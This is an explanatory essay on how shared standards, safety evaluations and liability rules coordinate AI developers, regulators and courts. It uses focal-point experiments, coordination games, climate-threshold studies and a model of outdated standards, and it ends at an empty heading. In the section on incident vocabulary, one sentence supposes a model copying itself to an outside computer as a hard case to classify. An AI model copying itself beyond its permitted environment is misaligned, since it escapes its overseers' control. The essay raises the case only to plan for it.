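# Shared reference standards for AI coordination, and what happens when they are outdated or captured

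## What a shared reference is and the three kinds that matter for AI

In AI governance, a shared reference is a standard, test or legal rule that several parties use, and know the others use, to decide what to do. The parties are AI developers, the businesses that buy their systems, auditors, regulators, courts and insurers. They all have to judge, in some form, whether a system is safe enough and whether its developer was careful enough, and the best answer for each depends on what the others will accept. For example, a developer gains little from a test that no regulator recognises, and an insurer can hardly price a policy without some idea of what a court will count as carelessness.

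Many documents could serve as shared references for AI. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) points to datasets of more than 200 American laws and regulations on AI and more than 1,400 international standards that are about AI or relevant to it. It reports that firms do not know which of these to follow, or which auditors to hire to check their compliance. Most of these documents therefore do not work as shared references, however good their contents.

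### Three conditions

A document works as a shared reference when the parties know it, they know that the others know it, and it is specific enough to settle a case. The need for the second condition is the least obvious, and the usual illustration comes from the economist Thomas Schelling.

Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, imagines a couple who lose each other in a department store, with no agreed meeting place and no way to communicate. Knowing where his wife would like to go is not enough for the husband, because she is trying to predict where he will go, which depends on where he thinks she will go, and so on. If the store has four floors and each of them picks one at random, they pick the same floor with probability 4 × (1/4 × 1/4), or one in four.

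People usually do better than that, because something in the situation stands out to both of them. Schelling called this a focal point, an option people settle on because each expects the others to settle on it. When he asked an informal sample to name heads or tails, with a prize for matching a partner, 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails. Two people drawn from that group would match about three times in four, compared with one time in two by guessing, although the only advantage of heads is that people expect it. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, makes the general point that when several outcomes would each be stable, anything in people's shared culture or surroundings that draws attention to one of them can lead people to expect that everyone will follow it, which makes following it rational.

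Schelling solves the couple's problem with a conspicuous sign that gives the information booth on the ground floor as the meeting place for anyone separated. If the management had instead sent each spouse the same advice in a private letter, both would know about the booth, but neither would know that the other knew, and the husband might reasonably doubt whether his wife would go there. The letters would produce mutual knowledge, where everyone knows the fact, while the sign produces common knowledge, where everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) sets out.

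Philosophers dispute whether anyone ever has common knowledge in the strict sense, and nobody in a compliance department reasons through endless layers of who knows what. Knowing that the others know is probably enough for most purposes in AI governance, and publishing a document in a place that everyone consults will normally achieve it. The European Union's Official Journal is such a place. CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards bodies, adopted EN 18286, a standard on how AI providers manage quality, on 12 July 2026. The European Commission published the reference to it in the Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. In the three months between, a provider could follow the standard but could not yet rely on every national regulator to judge compliance by it.

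Schelling's experiments with maps illustrate why specificity matters in a shared reference. He gave people a map with one house and many crossroads and asked where they would go to meet a partner. The eleven who chose the house all met, while the four who chose a crossroads each picked a different one. A rule that AI systems must be "fair" resembles the crossroads, since two honest auditors can apply it to the same product and reach opposite verdicts. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, which Faveri and colleagues describe, is closer to the house because it bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Whether such an audit exists has a yes or no answer, though judging its quality is harder.

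A focal point need not be fair or the best option available. In another of Schelling's games, matching on heads paid one player $3 and the other $2, while matching on tails reversed the sums. Of the 22 people who would get the smaller sum from heads, 15 chose it anyway, because they expected their partners to choose it and would get nothing if they didn't match.

### Standards, evaluations and liability rules

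Three kinds of shared reference do most of the work in AI: formal standards, safety evaluations and liability rules.

A formal standard is a document of requirements or guidance that a recognised standards body has approved under published rules. One important use of standards is to divide labour. In *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, Yoo (2026), a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that an AI product typically passes from a data supplier to the developer of a large general model, then to a firm that adapts the model to a task, and finally to the business that uses it. Standards settle which of them does what and let each verify the others' work. Yoo thinks the only alternative is for a single company to supply the whole system. That seems too strong, since firms can also write contracts with each other, though they would have to negotiate the same terms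 again with every new partner.

Usage differs on whether a standard is voluntary by definition. ANSI's *Standards Alliance Handbook* (2022) explains that ISO and IEC, the main international standards bodies, define a standard as something that may be mandatory or voluntary, while the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade uses "standard" for voluntary documents and "technical regulation" for mandatory ones. The trade usage is more helpful here because it separates what a document requires from whether anyone has to comply. A voluntary standard can still become the core of a law. According to the US government's International Trade Administration, the same agreement requires governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, except where a standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for the government's aim.

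A safety evaluation tests what an AI system can or will do, in order to judge its risks. It supplies facts about a particular system, which a general document cannot contain. For example, to test a program that ranks job applicants by their CVs, a tester might feed it 1,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in whether the name is a man's or a woman's, and count how often the ranking changes. If it changes in 40 pairs, somebody still has to decide whether that is too many, and compared with what. Australia's Productivity Commission, a government advisory body that Yoo quotes with approval, argues for comparing a system with the realistic alternative, so that a self-driving algorithm is judged against a competent licensed driver rather than a world without road deaths. For the CV program, the alternative is a human recruiter, who might well do worse than 40 in 1,000.

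Under liability rules, a court decides after someone is harmed whether the defendant met the standard of care, the level of caution below which a party is negligent, and orders compensation if it did not. Everybody knows that these rules exist and that the state will enforce them, so they easily meet the conditions about knowledge, but they are not very specific. Colorado's AI act of 2024, in the form the legislature first passed, required developers and deployers to use "reasonable care" to avoid discrimination. That phrase doesn't specify, for example, how many pairs of CVs a developer should test, so the lawyers on both sides will look for an answer in published standards and test results. The court therefore relies on details written by a standards committee that has no power to impose them.

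### One product in the EU, California and Singapore

Suppose a company trains a large language model, uses it to build the CV-ranking program, and sells the program unchanged in three places. Suppose also that the model is big enough to fall under the special rules for the most capable models.

In the EU, the AI Act treats recruitment systems as high-risk. CEN and CENELEC write the detailed standards, and the Commission reviews them. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that once the Commission has cited a standard in the Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers (a "presumption of conformity"). The developer of a hiring tool may check its compliance itself. National market surveillance authorities enforce the rules, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026).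 The provider of the underlying model has a separate duty to evaluate it for systemic risks, which the Commission oversees directly.

The European Union postponed its high-risk duties for hiring systems this year, and they now start on 2 December 2027 (Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, 2026). Late standards were part of the reason. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says that delays in preparing standards and in setting up national authorities and checks had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Providers still lacked an agreed way to meet duties that were already in law.

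California's legislature has mostly required disclosure. Yoo describes two of its statutes. One, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data, and the AI company xAI has challenged it in court. The other requires developers of frontier models to share summaries of how they assessed catastrophic risks, and the state's Attorney General can seek penalties if they don't. Neither statute sets a level of fairness for ranking job applicants. Courts consider that question under employment-discrimination law when a rejected applicant sues. Since October 2025, the state's civil rights regulations have made anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant evidence in such a case. So a judge or jury may assess fairness after the applicant has been rejected, with the developer's own evaluation as evidence.

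Singapore has relied more on voluntary tools. In 2022, its Infocomm Media Development Authority launched AI Verify, a framework that combines technical tests with questions about a company's internal processes. Developers can run it themselves or hire a tester. AI Verify sets no pass mark, and companies face no fine for skipping it. Any enforcement comes largely from customers, such as a bank that can buy from another company if it doesn't get a test report. The courts can also decide negligence claims under the common law.

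The developer could use one bias test in all three places, filing it in Europe as part of its technical documentation, producing it in California as evidence of care, and showing it to the bank in Singapore. This works only if the regulator, the court and the bank all accept it as a proper test. If each wants its own version, the developer pays for three tests, and nobody can easily compare the results. Faveri and colleagues call the remedy regulatory interoperability, meaning deliberate overlap and consistency between rules, for instance when several countries build the same standard into their regulations.

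### Process standards and performance standards

A process standard sets requirements for how an organisation works, so a developer can meet all of them and still sell a poor product. EN 18286 is a process standard. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a set of requirements and guidance for defining, implementing and maintaining a quality management system in any sector. Such a system consists, roughly, of written procedures, named people in charge and records that an outsider can inspect.

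A performance standard fixes what the product must achieve. For the CV program, such a standard might require that the share of women shortlisted be at least four fifths of the share of men. Say 100 men and 100 equally qualified women apply, and the program shortlists 50 of the men and 30 of the women. The ratio is 0.6, below the required 0.8, so the program fails. Its developer could still pass a process audit, having run the test, recorded the gap and opened a file on how to close it. A competitor with no procedures would fail that audit but might reach a ratio of 0.9 by luck and meet the performance standard.

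That seems a strong case for performance standards, and the Productivity Commission favours regulating outcomes where possible, partly because rules tied to a particular technology date quickly. But an outcome has to be measurable before anyone can require it. Yoo cites a 2022 standard for automated driving from the engineering association IEEE. It lists 23 attributes that an inspector can verify and another six that only real-world use can demonstrate. A regulator who must decide before the product goes on sale can judge those six only by how the company works. The share of such attributes is presumably larger for a general-purpose language model than for a car, because nobody can list the model's uses in advance.

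### Outdated and captured references

A shared reference is outdated when people still use it after the technology or knowledge it describes has changed. It is captured when one party's actions have shifted its content, interpretation or data away from the common purpose and towards that party's own interest.

The sign in the department store can become outdated or captured. It becomes outdated if the management moves the information booth to the third floor and forgets to change the sign, so couples keep meeting at an empty spot by the escalator. It is captured if the café's owner pays the management to name the café on the sign instead, so couples meet there and buy coffee. In both cases, couples still find each other by following the sign, and neither spouse would do better by ignoring it alone.

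## Which coordination problems a shared reference solves

The couple in the department store have an easy problem, because both want to meet and neither cares where. AI developers and governments often disagree about which standard to adopt, and sometimes one of them would gain by not adopting a shared standard at all. Game theorists sort such situations by their payoffs. Four simple games cover most of the cases that matter in AI governance, and a shared reference is more useful in some than in others.

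In the tables below, one party picks a row and the other picks a column, each without seeing the other's choice. Every cell gives the row party's payoff, then the column party's. The numbers are illustrative. An outcome is stable (a Nash equilibrium) when neither party could gain by changing its own choice alone.

### Pure coordination

Suppose two AI companies must choose between two forms for reporting accidents. The forms are equally good, but the companies can learn from each other's accidents only if they use the same one.

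| | Company 2: Form A | Company 2: Form B |
|---|---|---|
| **Company 1: Form A** | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| **Company 1: Form B** | 0, 0 | 4, 4 |

If each company picks a form by coin toss, they match half the time and each gets 2 on average. If a regulator names Form A in a place that both consult, each expects the other to use it and gets 4. Nobody has to enforce the choice, since a company that abandons Form A alone drops from 4 to 0.

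A bad form stays in use for the same reason. If someone later designed a form worth 6 to each company, neither would gain by adopting it alone.

### Coordination with rival preferences

Suppose two governments are choosing a common test for AI systems. Companies in one country already use a different test from companies in the other, so each government would like its own country's test to be chosen.

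| | Government 2: Test A | Government 2: Test B |
|---|---|---|
| **Government 1: Test A** | 5, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Government 1: Test B** | 0, 0 | 3, 5 |

Both governments do better with either common test than with none, but if each insists on its own, both get nothing. Suppose each insists five times in eight, the rate at which the other does equally well by insisting or conceding. They then choose the same test only 47% of the time and average about 1.9 each. If they settled on one test, even the government that gave up its own would get 3.

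A shared reference moves the conflict over which test wins to the meeting where somebody chooses the reference. A government that can publicly commit to Test A leaves the other with a choice between payoffs of 3 and 0. A country with a large market can make that commitment more believable, because foreign companies will want to sell there anyway. The winner could also pay the loser 1, which leaves both with 4, or concede on some other standard.

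Rival preferences can also weaken a focal point when nobody has the power to choose for everyone. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) asked people to imagine choosing between two Chicago buildings, the famous Sears Tower and the AT&T Building across the street. They would win money only if a partner, with whom they couldn't communicate, chose the same building. When a match paid both players $100, 90% of 60 people chose the Sears Tower. When matching at the Sears Tower paid one player $101 and the other $100, and matching at the AT&T Building paid the reverse, only 60% of 99 people chose the Sears Tower. Two people drawn from the equal-pay group would match 82% of the time, and two from the unequal group about 52%, close to the 50% they would get by tossing coins.

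The same thing happened with real money when Crawford and colleagues paid students in a classroom game for choosing the same letter, X or Y, as an anonymous partner. When a match paid each player $5, the expected rate of matching was 64%. It was 38% when the two players' payoffs differed by ten cents, and 46% and 47% when they differed by $1 and $5. Coin tosses would match 50% of the time, so a lower rate can arise only if players in one role lean towards X while players in the other lean towards Y.

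Van Elten and Penczynski (2019), in *Coordination games with asymmetric payoffs*, looked for the reasoning behind such failures. They had 142 students in Mannheim and Heidelberg play similar games in teams of two, with each student writing a message to persuade their teammate. With equal payoffs, 96% of the students suggested X and the expected matching rate was 93%. A payoff difference of about four euro cents reduced the matching rate to 49%, and larger differences left it at about that level. In the equal game, students mostly wrote that X was the obvious choice. In the unequal games, most of those who reasoned about the other team assumed it would start from its own larger payoff. One student offered to take the worse option because the other team would probably insist on the better one. If both teams reason this way, both give way and they fail to match.

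These results are hard to reconcile with Schelling's informal games, in which most of the people who stood to get the smaller prize from heads still chose heads. The later experiments are better evidence, since they compared equal with unequal payoffs and some of them paid real money. Coordination is probably easier for a standards committee than these experiments suggest, because its members can talk to each other for years. The experiments apply more directly to thousands of businesses choosing separately among published tests. If each test suits some businesses better than others, publishing a well-known one may not lead them all to choose the same test.

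### The assurance game

In the assurance game, both parties want the same outcome, but each is afraid to pursue it alone. It is also called the stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone. Suppose two developers can each finish their safety tests before releasing their models or release them now.

| | Developer 2: Wait | Developer 2: Release |
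|---|---|---|
| **Developer 1: Wait** | 5, 5 | 0, 4 |
| **Developer 1: Release** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both developers would like to wait together. But a developer who waits while the other releases gets nothing, so waiting makes sense only if the other is at least two-thirds likely to wait. If the other is equally likely to wait or release, waiting is worth 2.5 on average and releasing is worth 3.

A shared reference can give developers confidence in each other that they would otherwise lack. An agreement to "test adequately" does little for that confidence, because each developer may suspect the other of reading it loosely. An agreed list of tests with published results does more, though it can't reassure a developer who thinks the other lacks the money or will to finish them.

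Anthropic has written this worry into its safety policy. Mengesha (2026) notes in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that the company allows itself to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without those safeguards. Mengesha rightly counts this as a relaxation of commitments, but in an assurance game, a developer that would never relax its commitments might receive a payoff of 0.

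### The prisoner's dilemma

The assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma if a developer who releases alone captures most of the market and so gets 6 instead of 4.

| | Developer 2: Wait | Developer 2: Release |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer 1: Wait** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| **Developer 1: Release** | 6, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each developer now does better by releasing, whatever the other does, so both release and get 2 each, although they could have had 5 each by waiting. Confidence in the other's restraint no longer helps, because a developer who is certain that its rival will wait has even more to gain by releasing. A shared reference alone therefore does not change the outcome.

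A shared reference can still make a penalty possible. Suppose a regulator imposes a fine worth 3 on anyone who releases a model before finishing an agreed list of tests. If it catches every breach, releasing alone yields 3 and releasing together yields −1, so waiting is always better. If it catches half, the expected fine is 1.5. Releasing alone then yields 4.5 and releasing together yields 0.5, which puts the developers back in the assurance game. If it catches fewer than a third, they are still in the prisoner's dilemma. The list defines what the regulator should look for, but the fine's effect depends mostly on how often the regulator checks and what it can see.

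Developers who expect to compete for years can also keep an agreement to wait, because each can threaten to stop waiting if the other breaks it. A developer that releases early then gains 1 in the first round but loses 3 in every later round. The threat works only if each developer can tell whether the other has broken the agreement, so they also need an agreed test and a way to check.

Abbott and Snidal's *International "Standards" and International Governance* centres its account of standards on the distinction between coordination and the prisoner's dilemma. In coordination, a standard becomes more useful as more people adopt it. In the prisoner's dilemma, one party's conduct harms others who have no say in it. The paper also separates physical or technological spillovers from those that arise when governments make policy. Railway gauges are a physical example of coordination, and drifting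 smoke is a physical example of the prisoner's dilemma. In policy, two countries with incompatible approval forms have a coordination problem, while two countries that each weaken their safety rules to attract companies have a prisoner's dilemma. A common form would solve the approval problem but do very little to stop the countries from weakening their rules.

The game the leading AI developers are playing depends on whether releasing first is worth more than waiting together. Someone who expects the winner to take most of the market will see a prisoner's dilemma, while someone who thinks an unsafe release could ruin everybody, including the company responsible, has more reason to see an assurance game.

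### What happens when nobody knows where the danger begins

Fear of a shared disaster can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem, but only if people know roughly how to avoid the disaster. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, who played in groups of ten.

Each student started with €31, including €20 that they couldn't spend during the game. They could contribute up to ten poker chips at 10 cents each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip contributed returned 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips in total, every member lost €15. Before deciding, the students proposed a group target and pledged a personal contribution, but neither was binding.

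If everyone gave 15 chips, each student would spend €6, receive €7.50 and finish with €32.50. If nobody gave anything, each would finish with €16. A student who gave nothing while the other nine gave 15 would save €6 but lose the group's protection and finish with €22.75. Anyone who expected the others to keep their word would therefore expect to finish with less by cheating.

Barrett and Dannenberg ran ten groups in this version and ten in each of three others. In the first, the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. In the second, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and a computerised spinning wheel picked it after the students had contributed. In the third, both the loss and the threshold were uncertain.

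| What was uncertain | Average group target proposed | Average total pledged | Average total contributed | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

When students knew the threshold, 98% contributed at least what they had pledged. Each of the two failures came from one person who gave far less than promised. When students didn't know the threshold, they proposed higher targets but contributed about half as much, and 82% fell short of their pledges (75% when the loss was uncertain too).

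The collapse happened mostly because an expensive chip costs the student who buys it more than that student gains. With the threshold anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, each additional chip in that range cuts the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to the buyer, plus the 5 cents that every chip returns, but an expensive chip costs €1. The group as a whole gains €2 from it, so each student would like the others to buy it. If all ten students had given 20 chips each, they would have been certain to avoid the loss and would have finished with €30 each.

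A little uncertainty need not do the same damage. With these payoffs, the last expensive chip is worth its price to the buyer if it cuts the chance of disaster by at least 6.3 percentage points. This happens when the possible thresholds span no more than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg tested for such a dividing line in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. As they had predicted, behaviour changed sharply around it. Cooperation succeeded when the uncertainty was small and failed when it was large.

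AI developers face a harder version of this problem, because nobody can give them reliable odds. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* found that uncertainty did particular harm when players knew neither the threshold nor how likely its possible values were, but that early signals of people's willingness to contribute and share the burden fairly helped. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that people cooperate more when they fear a threshold they can't locate than when there is no threshold.

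Mengesha applies threshold experiments to frontier AI and writes that cooperation collapses when either the location or the consequences of a threshold are uncertain. Barrett and Dannenberg's results support this claim only for location. Developers may therefore not need to agree on how bad an AI disaster would be, as long as they agree that it is worth avoiding and know how to avoid it.

### Counting translations across borders

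Governments can coordinate without a common standard if they work out how each country's rules correspond to every other's. For n countries, that takes n(n−1)/2 comparisons. If the countries instead map their rules to one common reference, they need only n mappings.

| Regimes | Pairwise translations | Translations to a common reference |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 10 | 45 | 10 |
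| 27 | 351 | 27 |

A common reference saves nothing among three countries, since they need three translations between their regimes either way. Among ten countries, it cuts the number of translations from 45 to 10, and an eleventh country would add one more instead of ten. The saving is probably smaller in practice, because two countries that hardly trade AI products can skip translating between their regimes. Going through a common reference also means translating twice. If each step preserves 95% of the relevant detail, about 90% survives both, so two close trading partners may still prefer a direct agreement.

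Repeated checks are expensive mainly because they cost a small company as much as a large one. Suppose an assessment costs €60,000 and five countries each require their own. The total is €300,000, or 30% of revenue for a company with annual sales of €1 million and 0.3% for one with €100 million. A single assessment that all five accept would save each company €240,000, and without it the smaller one might not sell abroad. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe fragmented AI rules as a non-tariff barrier (an obstacle to trade other than a tax on imports) and argue that it favours large established firms.

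Wasi and colleagues propose a machine-readable "nutrition label" for AI systems that would report measures of bias, energy use and the origins of the training data. Each country could keep its own legal limits and read the figures it needed from the same file. They expect such labels to spread through purchasing rules, as happened with the software bill of materials, a list of the components in a piece of software. The US government required its suppliers to provide these lists, and no treaty was necessary. That seems a realistic route for AI, at least where governments are large customers.

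### Where a shared reference would help most in AI

The value of a shared reference depends on both how much coordination is worth and how much the reference raises the chance of it. Suppose it would be worth 10 to have companies report accidents on a common form, and 1,000 to have a ban on some dangerous kind of AI that no one secretly breaks. If publishing the form raises the chance that companies report in the same way from 20% to 80%, publishing it is worth 6. If publishing the ban, with no means to check compliance, raises the chance that everyone complies by a tenth of a percentage point, publishing it is worth 1. If it raised that chance by a full percentage point, it would be worth 10, more than the form. People who disagree about these chances can therefore reasonably rank the options differently.

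A common vocabulary for incidents and a common format for test reports probably come first. Few companies care much whether a serious failure is called "level 3" or "category C", so choosing a shared label is close to a pure coordination problem. Mengesha points to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose standard classification of nuclear incidents lets different organisations communicate in a crisis without first renegotiating their terms. AI incidents are harder to classify. If a model copied itself to an outside computer and then failed to do anything with the copy, officials would have to decide whether that counted as an escape or a near miss. It would be better to debate such cases before they happen.

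Even rival governments might be able to agree on shared protocols. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, considered whether joint safety work would advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a rival the opportunity to do harm. They concluded that shared protocols and verification research may be suitable areas for cooperation. Tests of whether an AI model can help with biological weapons are more delicate, because the tests themselves can contain information that governments want to keep secret. Two governments could agree on how to report such a test without exchanging the questions.

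Mutual recognition of audits ranks next. It would save companies more money than a common vocabulary, and the translation arithmetic favors it. But each regulator would have to trust auditors it doesn't supervise, and would answer to its own public if they passed something dangerous. Countries' preferences also conflict, since each would like the others to accept the audits its own companies already buy. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute has said evaluations can't yet certify a system as safe. Regulators could therefore more easily accept each other's checks on whether a company ran the required tests than each other's verdicts on whether the system is safe.

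Agreed triggers for slowing development could be far more valuable than either, but they are less likely to work. The 2026 calls to pace frontier AI, so that safety work keeps up with the most capable models, depend on such a trigger. Developers have to know when to slow down, by how much, and whether their rivals are doing the same.

Most treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set thresholds by the amount of computation used to train a model, which authorities can measure more easily than danger. The proposed thresholds run from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. The EU uses 10²⁵ to identify general-purpose models with systemic risk. If a treaty fixed one number, everyone would know exactly where the threshold was, but they still wouldn't know at what point models become dangerous. A developer who slightly exceeded the threshold would therefore have little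 reason to think that doing so had caused any harm.

Climate negotiators have already faced this problem. Barrett and Dannenberg observe that governments agreed in 2009 to keep warming below 2°C, then pledged too little to do it. They recommend using something other than the target to change countries' incentives. Under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which made joining worthwhile as long as enough others joined. Countries that wanted developers to pause at an agreed AI trigger could likewise refuse to buy models from those that passed it without pausing. Scholefield and colleagues go further and propose giving a network of national AI safety institutes the authority to pause development when the risks are unacceptable.

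Under Mengesha's gentler proposal, a public authority would keep a registry of possible AI emergencies, and developers, cloud companies and government agencies would file plans for what they would do in each. Mengesha thinks that transparency without a legal commitment may be enough to improve coordination substantially. That is plausible where the parties already want to act together and lack only information about each other. The Magdeburg students' broken pledges suggest that it is not enough in a prisoner's dilemma. In that case, the registry might work better with another of Mengesha's ideas, a bond that a company forfeits if it fails to act when its own trigger is met.

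A shared reference helps least with restraint that nobody can verify. If a company promises not to use its best model for some kind of secret research, its rivals can't tell whether it has kept the promise, however carefully the promise is worded. An agreement may still hold if each side would behave the same way without it. In November 2024, for example, the United States and China agreed to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and presumably neither wanted a machine to make that decision anyway.

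Better verification could move some promises higher up the list. Bucknall and colleagues write that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together during the Cold War on methods for checking nuclear tests, which helped them reach arms control agreements. Large training runs are a promising candidate for verification because they need many specialised chips, which come from a few suppliers.

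### When variety is better

Parties are better off without a common reference when their needs differ so much that the poor fit outweighs the benefit of coordinating. In the game with two governments, suppose each gets m instead of nothing when they use different tests. A common test gives them 8 in total, so it beats separate tests when m is below 4. But the government that gives up its own test gets only 3, so when m is between 3 and 4, it will refuse the common test unless the other government compensates it, even though the common test is still better overall. When m is above 4, they should keep separate tests. Regulators of medical AI and of hiring software may well be better off with separate tests, since the mistakes that matter to them have little in common.

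Variety is also useful while nobody knows which test is best. Suppose each of three tests misses 30% of dangerous models. If the whole industry uses only one test, 30% of dangerous models pass. If every model takes all three, and the tests' mistakes are unrelated, only 2.7% of dangerous models pass them all. Using all three also produces more false alarms. If each test wrongly flags 10% of safe models, about 27% of safe models will fail at least one. That may be acceptable if failing leads to a closer look, but much less so if it blocks a sale.

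Standards writers can sometimes reduce the work of translating between reports by fixing their format, while still letting developers choose the tests. Under Wasi and colleagues' proposal, a developer would have to report at least one overall measure of fairness and one that compares groups, and explain the choice. If the developers of two hiring programs reported different measures, a regulator would know where to find them in each report but would still have to work out which program was fairer.

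## How an inaccurate shared reference can be worse than none

In most of the games above, it didn't matter whether the shared reference was accurate. Form A was as good as Form B, and the couple in the department store could have met at any counter. But a safety standard usually also makes a claim about the world, such as how much testing is enough, and that claim may be wrong. Companies that follow a wrong standard because their rivals follow it may end up further from the truth than if each had trusted its own engineers.

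Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, worked out when an inaccurate shared reference is worse than none. They wrote about central bank statements and official statistics, which move markets partly because every trader knows that the other traders have seen them. They mention that Australia switched from monthly to quarterly trade figures because noise in the monthly figures seemed to make financial prices too volatile. Their model can be applied to a safety standard with little change.

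### The model

Suppose many companies must each decide how many weeks to test a new kind of AI system before releasing it. Nobody knows the right number, which depends on the risk. Each company can see the number recommended by a published standard, which every other company also sees, and an estimate by its own engineers, which no other company sees. Both numbers are right on average, but each contains random error.

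The precision of a clue is 1 divided by its average squared error. The standard has precision a, and each engineer's private estimate has precision b. If b is 1, a private estimate is typically off by about a week. If a is 0.2, the standard is typically off by about 2.2 weeks.

Each company wants to be close to the right number, with weight 1 − r, and close to what the other companies do, with weight r. At r = 0.75, it cares three times as much about matching as about being right, perhaps because courts and customers will compare it with its rivals. Its best choice is then:

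(1 − r) × its estimate of the right number + r × its estimate of the average choice

Morris and Shin also assume that a company gains by matching the others more closely than its rivals do, and that its rivals lose exactly as much. These gains and losses cancel out across the industry, so society's welfare depends only on how far companies are from the right number.

A company that cared only about accuracy would give the standard a weight of a/(a + b) and its engineers the rest. To find what companies do when they also want to match, suppose each gives the standard some weight w. A company can't see its rivals' private estimates, but it expects them to centre on the right number, so its best guess about them is its own best estimate of that number. It therefore expects the average choice to be w × the standard + (1 − w) × its own best estimate. Putting this into the expression above gives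 its engineers a weight of (1 − rw) × b/(a + b). In equilibrium, this must equal 1 − w, the weight every other company gives its engineers. Solving for w gives:

w = a/(a + b(1 − r))

This weight is larger than a/(a + b), the weight justified by accuracy alone, whenever r is above zero. With a = 0.2, b = 1 and r = 0.75, companies give the standard a weight of 0.44 instead of 0.17.

A company that wants to match its rivals can choose a number closer to the standard than its own best estimate without making any mistake. Suppose the standard recommends 8 weeks of testing, a company's engineers recommend 10, and the company's best estimate is 9.67. It expects its rivals' estimates to average 9.39, because their engineers probably say about 9.67 and the rivals also take some account of the standard. It expects its rivals to expect an average of 9.16, and each further step brings the figure closer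 to 8. Because it wants to match, the company gives these expectations some weight and tests for 9.11 weeks, although it believes 9.67 would be better.

### When the standard does net harm

The average squared error of the companies' choices is w²/a + (1 − w)²/b, which works out as:

(a + b(1 − r)²)/(a + b(1 − r))²

With no standard, each company would follow its own engineers and the error would be 1/b. The error with the standard is larger than this, so the standard does net harm, when a is below (2r − 1)b. If companies care about accuracy at least as much as about matching, r is at most 0.5 and the standard can't do net harm, however imprecise it is.

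The table uses b = 1 and r = 0.75, which puts the dividing line at a = 0.5. The error without a standard is 1.00.

| Precision of the standard | Weight justified by accuracy | Weight companies give it | Error with the justified weight | Error with the actual weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 1.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

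Even the worst standard in the table contains useful information, because companies that gave it the justified weight would reduce their error to 0.83. The harm comes entirely from giving it more weight than that.

Of the 1.30 in the first row, 0.99 comes from the standard's error, which all the companies share. Private errors partly cancel out, because some companies test for too long while others stop too early, but a standard that is too low tends to make the whole industry stop too early. Morris and Shin show that an authority concerned with the industry's average behaviour would therefore want companies to rely mostly on their private estimates. They admit that this example is simplistic, since private estimates often draw on the same information.

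### Adding age to the model

Morris and Shin's model covers a single moment. The following extension to an ageing standard is not theirs, and its numbers are purely illustrative.

Suppose a new standard has a precision of 4, which means an average squared error of 0.25. As the technology changes, the right number of weeks drifts away from the number in the standard. This adds 0.5 to the squared error each year, so after t years it is 0.25 + 0.5t. The companies' engineers keep up with the technology, so b stays at 1, and r is again 0.75.

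The standard becomes worse than none after 3.5 years, when its precision falls below 0.5 (equivalently, when its squared error exceeds 2). This assumes that companies know how much the standard has aged and trust it less each year. If they keep treating it as new, they still give it a weight of 0.94, and it becomes worse than none after 1.75 years.

| Age of the standard | Error if companies discount its age | Error if they don't |
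|---|---|---|
| New | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 1 year | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| 2 years | 0.78 | 1.11 |
| 3 years | 0.94 | 1.55 |
| 4 years | 1.05 | 2.00 |
| 5 years | 1.13 | 2.44 |

Companies that give the standard less weight as it ages limit the damage. Their error never rises above 1.33, because the standard eventually has almost no influence on them. If companies keep treating the standard as new, their error grows without limit. Even when companies have no interest in matching (r = 0), a standard that everyone treats as new becomes worse than none after 2.5 years.

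The dates depend on the assumed rate of drift. If the right number drifted half as fast, both would double, from 3.5 years to 7 and from 1.75 years to 3.5, so forgetting the standard's age would still halve its useful life.

### Are such bad references likely?

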